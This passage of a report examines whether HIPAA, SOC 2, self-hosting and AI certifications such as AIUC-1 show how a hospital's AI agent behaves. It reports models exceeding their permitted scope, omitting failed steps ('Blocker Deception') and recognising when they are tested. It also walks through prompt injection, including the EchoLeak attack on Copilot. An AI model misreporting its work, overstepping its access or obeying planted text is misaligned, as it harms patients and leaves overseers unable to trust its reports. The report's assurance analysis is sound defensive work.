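Installing every update immediately would have protected a hospital from the n8n flaw but exposed it to the malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting three days would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks and made almost no difference with n8n. It therefore seems sensible to delay routine updates briefly but install fixes immediately for flaws that attackers already use. This exception applies to LiteLLM too, because CISA added an ordinary LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

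Limiting outgoing connections would have helped in either case. The March malware sent the stolen credentials to an outside server, which would have been much harder if the hospital's agent server could contact only a short list of approved addresses.

### Why a buyer might still run its own

The best argument for self-hosting is that each company that holds the letter can lose it, keep it too long or change its own terms. A hospital group that runs both the agent and an open-weight model can keep the letter from the agent vendor, the model provider and the monitoring company. Neither Anthropic's June 2026 retention rule for Claude Fable 5 nor the New York Times preservation order would have affected such a group. A court could still order the group to preserve its own logs, but the group would know about the order and could contest it.

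Self-hosting also makes it clear where the data is. DORA requires a bank's contracts to state the data's location, which is much easier when the data is in the bank's own building in Frankfurt. The bank loses this advantage if the agent sends its prompts to a model in another country.

Control over model versions may matter more than either of these in the long run. A provider can update or retire a model, and the buyer then can't learn much about the new one from tests of the old one. With an open-weight model, the hospital group can keep the same file for years and repeat its earlier tests on it. It can also test a replacement for as long as it likes before switching. The group has to actually run these tests, though, because keeping an old model without reviewing it achieves little.

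Prompt injection remains a problem wherever the agent runs, because the agent still reads emails from outsiders.

### Staff, hardware and older models

One argument against self-hosting is that the buyer may have too few security staff. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ large security teams that watch their systems day and night. A hospital group may have only a handful of people, who also look after laptops and infusion pumps. If the group runs the agent in its own cloud account, the cloud provider still guards the buildings and maintains the hardware, but the group has to patch the agent, manage its tokens and read its alerts. I expect a small clinic would be safer with a competent hosted vendor, while a large bank that already runs hundreds of systems could reasonably choose either.

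Hardware cost depends heavily on the size of the model and how busy it is. Models process text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word in English. The following prices are invented but show how the comparison works. If each of the hospital group's 50,000 monthly calls uses 10,000 tokens and a provider charges $3 per million:

50,000 × 10,000 = 500 million tokens, and 500 × $3 = $1,500 a month

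A large open-weight model may need a server with eight AI chips. At $3 per chip per hour, with 730 hours in a month:

8 × $3 × 730 = $17,520 a month

Renting the server would cost the same as paying the provider only if the hospital group made about 12 times as many calls. A backup server would double the rental bill. The agent makes only about 68 calls an hour on average, so the group would be paying for chips that sit idle most of the time. A small model that fits on one chip would cost $2,190, which is close enough to the provider's price that other considerations could decide the choice, and salaries may then be the largest cost.

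The smaller model may also do worse work. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and those that fit on a single chip are further behind. Last year's capability may be good enough for sorting mail and drafting routine replies, but it is less likely to be enough for a disputed claim with 80 pages of correspondence. Benchmarks are a poor guide here, so the hospital group should run both models on a few hundred of its own old cases and count the errors. If the open-weight model puts even a few more payment plans a month on the wrong account, some patients will be worse off despite the gain in privacy.

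The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and some buyers rule them out for that reason. A model running on a hospital's own machines doesn't send prompts to its maker, so the usual worry about data going to China doesn't apply. The buyer might still worry about how the maker trained the model, which is hard to check whatever country it comes from.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a middle option in which another company runs the machines but can't easily see the data they process. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on its way to the model, but the computer running the model has to decrypt the data to use it. A confidential computing chip keeps that data in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't normally read.

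Before the hospital's software sends anything, the chip must provide a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded. Engineers call this attestation, but it is unrelated to the accountant's opinion in a SOC 2 report. If the program matches the approved version, the hospital's software encrypts the letter so that only that program can decrypt it, then sends it. The hospital group can then use a large model without buying hardware, and it relies less on the provider's promise that staff won't look at the data.

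The buyer does have to trust the approved program. If that program writes prompts to an outside log, the chip will still confirm that the approved program is running. The chips can also be attacked. In October 2025, academic researchers used inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from several makers' protected systems, though they needed physical access to the server. Such an attack is hard to carry out in a guarded data centre, but the buyer still depends on the data centre's physical security.

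Confidential computing probably doesn't change what HIPAA requires. A company that runs a model in protected memory is much like a cloud host without the encryption key, so the hospital group should still get a BAA from it.

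## Do these assurances say anything about how the agent behaves?

HIPAA compliance, a SOC 2 report and self-hosting give the hospital group very little evidence about how its agent will behave. HIPAA limits some of the harm a badly behaved agent can do, and a SOC 2 audit may test some of the vendor's checks around the model. None of the three requires anyone to measure how often the agent is wrong.

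The table lists six ways the agent can fail and what each assurance does about them.

| Failure | HIPAA | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a fact | Sets no accuracy standard | Rarely covers it | No effect |
| Acting on the wrong record | Applies if PHI reaches the wrong person | Covers matching checks, if the vendor has them | No effect |
| Using more access than the task needs | Prohibits it for most PHI | Covers permissions at the vendor, not at the hospital | No effect by itself |
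| Obeying planted text | Requires a risk analysis before and notices after a breach | Covers the vendor's filters, but not how well they resist new attacks | Lets the hospital block some ways out |
| Leaving out a failed step | Requires logs that may reveal it | Covers error alerts, if the vendor has them | Gives the hospital the logs |
| Changing after a model update | Requires a new evaluation if security is affected | Covers how the vendor approves its own changes | Prevents it, if the hospital runs an open-weight model |

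### Inventing a fact

Suppose the insurer's email about the knee patient contains no approval number, but the agent puts one in its draft reply to the family doctor. If the clerk who checks the draft misses it, the doctor may tell the patient that the insurer has approved the surgery.

HIPAA does not require a letter to be true. The Security Rule protects the "integrity" of electronic PHI, but this only means protecting the data from unauthorised changes or destruction. An agent with permission to write in a patient's record can therefore add a false statement without clearly breaking the rule. Patients have a right to ask for corrections, but they have to notice the mistake first.

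Models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on many topics and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Before those models came out, the firm had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

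These figures are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not its overall error rate. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline to answer the remaining 16. With a rate of 4%, it would give only one or two wrong answers.

A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either, so a buyer needs both the rate and the number of correct answers. The lowest rate on an Artificial Analysis page that predates GPT-6.2 is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, but only Claude Fable 5.2 got more answers right.

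The test also measures what a model remembers, whereas the hospital's agent has the letter and the patient's record in its prompt, so it would probably invent facts much less often than these rates suggest. The tendency to guess matters most when the documents lack something the agent needs, such as the approval number. A model prone to guessing might make one up instead of leaving the gap for a clerk to fill, as a cautious model would.

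The hospital group won't find any of this in the vendor's SOC 2 report, which may mention the model provider only as a supplier. Self-hosting doesn't make a model guess less, but a hospital that picks its own model can first compare how often different models guess.

### Acting on the wrong record

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 1% of them wrong. In 30 of those 100 errors it sends a letter to the wrong patient, and in the other 70 it sets up the wrong payment plan.

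The 30 letters are disclosures, so HIPAA's breach rules apply to each one. The 70 payment plans aren't disclosures if nobody sees another person's information. Yet a patient who has to pay $400 a month instead of $200 may suffer more than a patient whose letter went to a stranger who threw it away.

The vendor's SOC 2 report might not list any of the 100 cases as exceptions, because the vendor may have no control for matching patients to records. If its only relevant control is to log every action, the auditor could confirm that the log contains all 100 mistakes and report no exceptions.

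The vendor could prevent many of these mistakes with ordinary code that blocks changes to a record unless the name, date of birth and record number all match. An auditor can test this check properly because the code treats every case the same way. A SOC 2 report that lists such a control is more useful to the hospital group than one that lists only logging. Self-hosting doesn't prevent these mistakes, because the model can confuse two patients with the same name on any server.

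Tests of clinical agents suggest that buyers should assess how well an agent changes records separately from how well it looks up information. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 physician-written tasks in a simulated patient record system. The best model at the time, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the tasks that only required finding information but 54% of those that required an action, such as placing an order. Those models are long out of date, and current ones would very probably do better at both, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on a single overall score.

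Financial tests also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists τ³-Banking, a banking test for agents, among its "legacy evaluations". Even a current benchmark measures a model with the tester's tools and records. The hospital group's error rate also depends on the vendor's connectors and on how many duplicate or incomplete records the hospital has.

### Using more access than the task needs

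HIPAA helps more with this failure than with any other on the list, because its minimum necessary standard applies whether or not the agent would misuse the extra PHI.

A SOC 2 audit has a narrower scope. The auditor checks that each account in the vendor's system has the permissions someone approved for it. If the agent uses approved permissions to open 40 records for one case, the control has worked as described. The audit doesn't cover the hospital's own settings. Self-hosting can make the problem worse if the hospital's IT staff give the agent an administrator account to get the installation working and never change it.

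Some models are much more likely than others to go beyond what they are allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which the company gave its models hard or impossible tasks without its product safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted scope in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Impossible tasks are a good test because an agent that can't finish a job properly has a reason to look for a way around the limits. In the hospital, that might happen when the records system blocks access to a file and the agent finds a copy in a shared folder.

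The improvement is large, but a count of zero in a test doesn't guarantee zero in 10,000 real cases a month. The improvement also helps only customers whose vendors have stopped using the older model, and neither a BAA nor a SOC 2 badge shows which model a vendor uses.

### Obeying text planted in a document

OpenAI tests its models against two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, the malicious instructions are in an email, web page or other material that the model receives through a tool. Indirect attacks are the greater concern for the hospital group, because its agent reads letters from strangers all day.

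Models resist direct prompt-injection attacks much better than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in an August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. In October, GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

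TechRepublic points out that such percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a breach in real use. Nearly all the hospital's mail contains no attack. But someone who wants patients' records can send more than one email. If each of 25 emails had an independent 2.87% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be:

1 − 0.9713²⁵ ≈ 0.52

That calculation probably overstates the risk from a typical attacker. If one email fails, others that use the same trick are likely to fail too, and a manipulated model still needs a tool that can send the data out. But the calculation does show why a 97% success rate is much less reassuring against a person who keeps trying than against random mistakes.

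Some researchers try to limit what a manipulated agent can do, so that safety doesn't depend on the model spotting every trick. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed a safeguard called Multi-CaMeL for groups of agents that pass work to each other. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against it on one benchmark. On a separate benchmark, the agents' average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each individual agent, which is a small loss for an agent that handles patient records.

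However, a score of 0% depends on which attacks the benchmark contains. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but a buyer should still expect a model's results to get worse when someone invents better attacks.

HIPAA requires the hospital group and the vendor to consider this risk in advance, and its breach rules apply if PHI gets out. A SOC 2 audit may cover the vendor's filters and access limits. Self-hosting lets the hospital block connections to unknown servers, which would stop some leaks, but it wouldn't stop an agent from emailing a record to a stranger if sending email is part of its job.

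### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 has SOC 2 reports, and Microsoft offers a BAA for it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that Microsoft 365's AI assistant, Copilot, had a serious prompt injection flaw, which they named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee a single email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could send confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

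Copilot could read any email or file that the employee could (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), so the contents of any of them might have leaked. At a hospital, that could have included referral letters and spreadsheets of patients' debts.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. The two companies made it public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair only in the sense that it worked on a product people were using.

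Microsoft already had a filter to detect planted instructions, along with other safeguards to stop data from leaving, but the researchers got past all of them. An auditor who had tested those safeguards could have truthfully reported that they were all running throughout the audit period. Evidence that a filter was running is weak evidence that it would stop a new kind of attack.

Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using messages from outside the organisation in some situations. This part of the response wouldn't suit the hospital group, which bought its agent to read outside messages, so the group has to limit what the agent can do after reading them.

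### Leaving out a failed step

Suppose the billing system rejects the knee patient's payment plan because another user has locked the account. The agent writes in its closing note that the plan is in place, and a month later the patient gets a bill for the full $2,400.

This failure became more common in one respect with OpenAI's newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

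OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A vendor that builds its own agent on the same model shouldn't assume its agent benefits from them. The vendor would have to write similar instructions and test them.

Good test results may also mislead buyers. According to the system card's summary, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. This is plausible but hard to confirm. It gives the hospital group a reason to check real cases after the agent goes into use, as well as staged cases beforehand.

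HIPAA's requirement for activity logs can help if someone checks them, because the logs should show the rejected tool call even if the agent doesn't mention it. A SOC 2 audit may cover alerts for system failures, but the vendor's software may not count the rejected call as a failure, since the run finished normally. The hospital group could catch the problem without AI by comparing the plans the agent reported each day with those in the billing system. Self-hosting makes this slightly easier because the hospital group already has the logs.

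### Changing when the model is updated

An update can improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and scores two points higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index, so most vendors would readily upgrade. But it scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software code, because it was more likely to omit key facts. The test didn't involve hospital work, but a vendor that looked only at the overall score wouldn't know to check whether the agent's letters had become less complete.

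Vendors also have financial reasons to switch models. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra as 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. A vendor that pays for 50,000 calls a month from each of many customers might switch within days.

HIPAA requires a new evaluation when a change affects the security of electronic PHI. A vendor could reasonably conclude that moving to another model from the same provider under the same BAA doesn't affect security, even though the new model might write worse letters.

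A SOC 2 auditor tests whether the vendor reviewed and approved changes to its own software. Switching models may involve editing one line in a settings file, and a reviewer can approve that edit without running any tests. If the vendor's code refers to a model by a general name and the model provider decides which version to run, the version may change without the vendor having anything to approve.

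Self-hosting prevents unannounced changes only if the hospital group also runs the model.

### Does processing integrity fill the gap?

Processing integrity, an optional SOC 2 category, requires complete and accurate processing, so it seems to provide much of the missing assurance about how an agent behaves. A vendor could argue that an auditor who has tested its agent's accuracy has tested the agent's behaviour.

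SOC 2's processing integrity category has some bearing on how an agent behaves. Its five criteria cover the specifications for the processing, the inputs, the processing itself, the outputs and the stored records. The third calls for "policies and procedures over system processing", according to RSI Security's *What are the SOC 2 Processing Integrity Controls?* Its points of focus include defining what the processing should do, detecting and correcting errors, and recording what happened. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Academy* gives the example of a billing firm that sends its client a monthly list of bills, payments and adjustments. The auditor checks that the lists are complete, accurate and on time.

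The hospital's payment plans are quite similar to that example. The instalments should add up to what the patient owes, and ordinary code can check that they do. The audit firm Linford & Co advises companies that carry out transactions for clients to consider adding the category. By that standard, the agent vendor should have it.

Most companies leave processing integrity out of their SOC 2 reports. A 2023 study summarised by Pivot Point Security, a consultancy, found it in 16% of reports, compared with 34% for confidentiality and 71% for availability. SOC 2 Auditors' *SOC 2 Processing Integrity Criteria Explained (2026 Guide)* puts the share at over 40% for companies that sell online software and seek a Type 2 report, a figure it takes from Compyl, a compliance software vendor. The 2023 study seems more reliable because it counted reports. Either way, a buyer can't assume that a report covers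 processing integrity.

Even when it does, testing a control is different from measuring an error rate. Suppose the vendor's control is that its staff review 5% of cases each month and correct any mistakes they find. The auditor inspects the review records for several months, sees that staff did every review and made the corrections, and finds no exceptions. At a 1% error rate, the month's figures would look like this:

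- The agent handles 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong.
- Staff review 500 cases.
- If they choose the cases at random and miss nothing, they find and correct about 5 mistakes.
- About 95 mistakes remain.

The control worked as described, but 95% of the mistakes reached patients, doctors or the billing system. If the error rate rose to 3%, about 285 mistakes would reach them, and the auditor could still find no exceptions. The reviewers' records would provide an estimate of the error rate, 5 mistakes in 500 cases, but the auditor has no duty to publish it.

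The meaning of "accurate" also depends on the vendor's specification. A payment plan has a right answer, so the vendor can specify it precisely. A reply to a family doctor is harder to specify, because every sentence can be correct while the reply leaves out the one fact the doctor needed. A vendor may therefore specify only that the agent produces a draft in the hospital's template within five minutes. The auditor can test that, but the test doesn't show whether the draft is any good.

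A vendor could make the category much more informative by promising in the contract that no more than 1% of cases will contain a serious error, having qualified people check a random sample every month, and giving the hospital group the results. The auditor would then test the vendor's controls against this promise along with its other commitments. This would be closer to how banks validate a credit model. Some newer certifications also test an AI system's behaviour directly.

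The hospital group would still need to check which model produced the results. If the vendor switched models in the eleventh month of a twelve-month audit period, most of the sample would come from a model the agent no longer uses.

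## Which newer certifications test the AI system itself?

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closest to testing how an agent behaves, because its testers attack the agent and record what it does. The other new schemes mostly examine how a company manages AI or protects the systems around it. The AICPA wants SOC 2 auditors to pay more attention to AI, but its draft criteria wouldn't require them to measure how often an agent is wrong.

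| Scheme | What assessors examine | Who examines it | How often | What a pass lets a company say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 under the draft criteria | Security and other controls, some of them on AI | An accounting firm the vendor picks | Usually every year | An auditor gave an opinion on its controls |
| AIUC-1 | One agent's outputs under test, plus policies and controls | The standard's owner tests, and an approved firm audits | Tests every quarter, audit every year | It has a certificate for that agent |
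| ISO/IEC 42001 | The process for managing AI | A certification body | Every three years, with yearly checks | It has a certificate for its management system |
| HITRUST AI security | Security controls around an AI system | An outside assessor, then HITRUST | Every one or two years | It has a security certificate for that system |
| URAC | How a developer or user of health AI governs it | URAC | Usually every three years | It has URAC's accreditation |
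| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | How a hospital governs and monitors its AI | The Joint Commission, under a certification planned in 2025 | Not set in the 2025 guidance | For now, that it follows the guidance |

### The draft SOC 2 criteria

The AICPA published its draft in late October 2026, with 50 criteria instead of the current 61. Fitzgerald shows that all the cuts are in the required security category, which drops from 33 criteria to 20, while availability and confidentiality gain one each.

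The proposed SOC 2 update covers AI through new points of focus. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists their subjects: AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting bad data that a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. Fitzgerald cites a count in which AI appears in 17 of the 50 criteria, including 12 of the 20 on security. AI would therefore come up in every SOC 2 audit, but no criterion would be about AI alone.

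Points of focus would remain guidance, not requirements. An auditor could decide that an agent vendor with no filter for planted instructions still meets the relevant criterion because a person approves every email before the agent sends it. That might even be the better control. The AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI, so for now one auditor might accept a monthly chart of response times as "model monitoring", while another might ask for error rates.

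Some changes to the criteria themselves may matter more to the hospital group. The draft expands change management from one criterion to three, covering how a company authorises, tests and approves changes. That would give an auditor a firmer basis for asking what the vendor tested before it switched models. The draft also adds a point of focus on evaluating outside components, including AI models, APIs and plugins. A vendor like ContractPod, which named its AI suppliers only in a software table, could expect questions about how it vets them.

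The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. It proposes to apply the criteria to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier. If the agent vendor's first audit under the new criteria covered all of 2028, the hospital group would see the report in early 2029. Fitzgerald warns that accounting firms may disagree about when an engagement "begins" if its audit period spans the change.

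A companion draft revises the criteria for management's system description. In November, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that the AICPA was asking for comments on it. The description deserves as much attention as the tests, because a buyer learns from it which models and tools the audit covered. A KPMG training session for companies includes the description among the parts of a SOC 2 report that AI may affect.

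Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, told Umesh's publication that the revisions should "improve the usability of SOC 2 reports". They probably will, but they would leave the criteria for accurate processing optional.

### What AIUC-1 tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns AIUC-1, a standard with about 50 requirements in six domains. The start-up launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). The hospital examples below are invented.

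| Domain | Main concern | What could go wrong at the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks, and training on customers' data without consent | The agent puts one patient's diagnosis in another's letter |
| Security | Attacks and unauthorised tool calls | A planted instruction makes it email a record to a stranger |
| Safety | Harmful or offensive outputs | It gives a patient dangerous advice about painkillers |
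| Reliability | Invented facts and unreliable tool calls | It makes up an insurer's approval number |
| Accountability | Responsibility, oversight and plans for failures | Nobody at the vendor has authority to switch it off |
| Society | Misuse that harms people outside the company | Someone uses it to help plan a cyberattack |

Schellman, an audit firm, describes how a company gets the certificate. AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then tests the system in production with realistic attacks, looking for invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. The audit happens once a year, but the requirements listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* include outside tests at least every three months.

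This improves on a SOC 2 audit, which may confirm only that a prompt injection filter was running. The tests seem less suited to the hospital's everyday problems. Confusing two patients with the same name isn't an attack, and an agent that hides a failed step isn't on Schellman's list, although the list isn't exhaustive. The testers also don't have the hospital group's duplicate records or old billing system.

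Besides the certificate, a buyer also needs to know the number and kind of tests. If the testers put 500 questions to the agent and it invents nothing, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only invention rates above about 0.6%, by the same reasoning as for an auditor's sample. In 10,000 cases a month, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 letters with an invented fact. That limit holds only if the test questions resemble the hospital's cases.

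*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, identifies other weak points in the standard. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an agent that drafts letters and then sell the hospital group another that sets up payment plans. Zeltser also points out that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains.

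### Who has the certificate

The certified companies are mostly software firms selling to large businesses. KPMG, which calls itself the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI capability, lists other certified companies, including Fin (answering customers' questions), Harvey (legal work), and Cursor and Lovable (writing software). Fieldguide, whose software helps auditors, announced its certificate in May (Fieldguide, 2026). In November, the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

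BlackLine's product is probably the closest of these to the hospital group's payment plans. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* shows AIUC-1 certification for a product closer to healthcare, which coaches sales staff in insurance, finance and healthcare. Coaching sales staff is very different from changing a patient's account, so certificates for agents like the hospital group's still seem rare.

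Since June 2026, companies already in the registry have been able to add the AIUC-1 mark to their public entries, as the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced. This lets buyers check the claim without asking the vendor. The alliance also helped develop the standard, so the listing isn't an independent assessment.

Companies make different claims about what a pass proves. CompliancePoint, which advises on compliance, says it shows that an organisation takes AI governance seriously and has put tested controls in place. Fieldguide presented its certificate as proof that its agents operate safely. BSI, which audits part of the standard, promises agents that are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment" on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. CompliancePoint's claim is the most defensible, because whether an agent is reliable enough depends on the job. An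 error rate that is fine for sorting mail may be far too high for billing.

### The link to insurance

AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents. In February 2026, it announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial losses from data leaks and invented facts, and established insurers back it. Insurers can use the certificate to judge the risk.

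Such policies are plausibly needed. In *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, Hinton (2026) describes a study of insurers' regulatory filings by two RAND researchers, who found that some insurers exclude AI losses but most state no position. A hospital group with an ordinary liability policy may therefore not find out whether the policy covers an agent's mistakes until it makes a claim.

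Supporters also see insurance as the answer to vendors paying their own auditors. An insurer that pays when an agent fails has good reason to test it properly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument about developers of the most advanced models and proposes requiring them to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital. According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders similarly argue that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly.

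It is less clear how much AIUC itself would lose from a claim. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says that AIUC earns a commission through a partner insurer. Mindgard sells AI security testing and may see AIUC as a rival, but its account is consistent with established insurers backing the ElevenLabs policy. If AIUC earns only commission, the partner insurer pays the claims, while AIUC loses reputation and perhaps future business. That still gives AIUC a reason to test well, but a much weaker one than if it had to pay the claims itself.

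AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and profits from the insurance. If it fails a customer, it could lose both certification and insurance revenue. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on Moody's, the credit rating agency. Zeltser also compares AIUC with rating agencies, noting that they took payment from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

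An insurance policy is also poor evidence that an agent rarely fails, because insurers cover high-risk customers, such as teenage drivers, by charging them more. The premium and exclusions would be more informative, but vendors have little reason to publish them.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as already launched, but the AICPA's own magazine, Journal of Accountancy, reports that it is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027. A vendor that advertises the joint certification in December 2026 is either in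 the pilot or describing a separate SOC 2 report and AIUC-1 certificate.

Combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 makes sense. The SOC 2 part would cover who at the agent vendor can read the knee patient's letter, and the AIUC-1 part would cover what the agent does when a letter contains planted instructions. Calling the combination "comprehensive" goes too far, because neither part normally measures how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes at a particular hospital.

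The partnership might also strengthen the supervision of AIUC-1. AIUC approves the standard's auditors, while accounting firms answer to state licensing boards and have their work reviewed by other firms. If accounting firms do the joint work under the AICPA's attestation standards, those checks should apply to it. But the reviewers would need to know what a good prompt injection test looks like, and few accountants do yet. The AICPA also has its own interest in the offering, which gives its members a new service to sell.

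### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It requires a company to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and keep improving. An audit has two stages. According to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, the second checks whether the company follows its own policies and objectives in practice and has done at least one internal audit and one management review.

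The standard sets no maximum error rate. The agent vendor might well pass if it had decided that mistakes in 3% of cases were acceptable, measured them and reviewed the figures every quarter. A vendor with a far more accurate agent could fail because it had never done an internal audit. The certificate is therefore evidence that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk. The hospital group can ask for the risk assessment and the figures behind it, which a certified vendor should already have.

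Auditors are supervised more closely for ISO/IEC 42001 than for AIUC-1. National accreditation bodies approve the certifiers, and the American one granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published rules for these certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, sets out that certifiers may not act as consultants by giving clients company-specific advice. Those rules don't bind AIUC when it certifies agents, but its practice of helping customers fix gaps and then testing them would be hard to reconcile with the principle behind that ban. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, which separates the audit from that help, but not the technical tests.

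### HITRUST and the healthcare schemes

HITRUST offers two AI assessments, both launched in 2024. One leads to a security certificate and adds as many as 44 requirements on threats to AI systems, such as poisoned data and manipulated prompts. A company can get this certificate only in combination with one of HITRUST's ordinary security certificates. The other assessment uses 51 requirements to review how a company manages AI risk, and produces a report but no certificate.

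A hospital that already asks its suppliers for HITRUST certificates could reasonably ask for the AI security version too. It specifies protections for AI in more detail than a basic SOC 2 report, so a vendor has less freedom to choose easy requirements. But these protections don't prevent every error, and a well-protected model can still put the wrong number in a letter.

URAC, a non-profit that accredits health organisations, launched its AI accreditation in 2025, with separate versions for companies that develop AI and organisations that use it. Both concentrate on governance, including risk management, transparency and bias, so the scheme is more like a healthcare version of ISO/IEC 42001 than like AIUC-1.

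In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and AI companies. They said a voluntary certification would follow. The two organizations wrote the guidance for hospitals rather than vendors. They ask hospitals to monitor AI tools after they go into use and to report safety problems confidentially. If the hospital group did both, it would learn things about its agent that no vendor certificate could show, such as how often the agent confuses patients in the group's own records.

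### Do certified agents fail less often?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of failure rates between certified and uncertified agents, under AIUC-1 or any other scheme. A good comparison would give both kinds of agent the same tasks. Incident counts alone would mislead, as with HITRUST's breach figures, because careful vendors may be more likely to seek a certificate.

AIUC's quarterly tests could provide better evidence if the company published the results. Scores from before and after a vendor fixed its gaps would show whether certification improved the agent, at least on those tests. Insurance claims could help eventually, but AIUC announced its first policy only in February 2026. Most small failures would also never lead to a claim, since a patient who gets a wrong bill is more likely to phone the hospital than to sue.

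Any result would also go out of date quickly. Suppose AIUC tests the agent on 1 October, the vendor switches models on 20 November and the next test is on 1 January. The agent then runs for 42 days on a model that AIUC hasn't tested, and handles about 14,000 of the hospital group's cases in that time. Annual schemes could leave a new model untested for most of a year, so AIUC-1 does better here. CFO Dive's coverage of KPMG's certified agent quotes a warning that confidence will require "continued monitoring, testing and human accountability".

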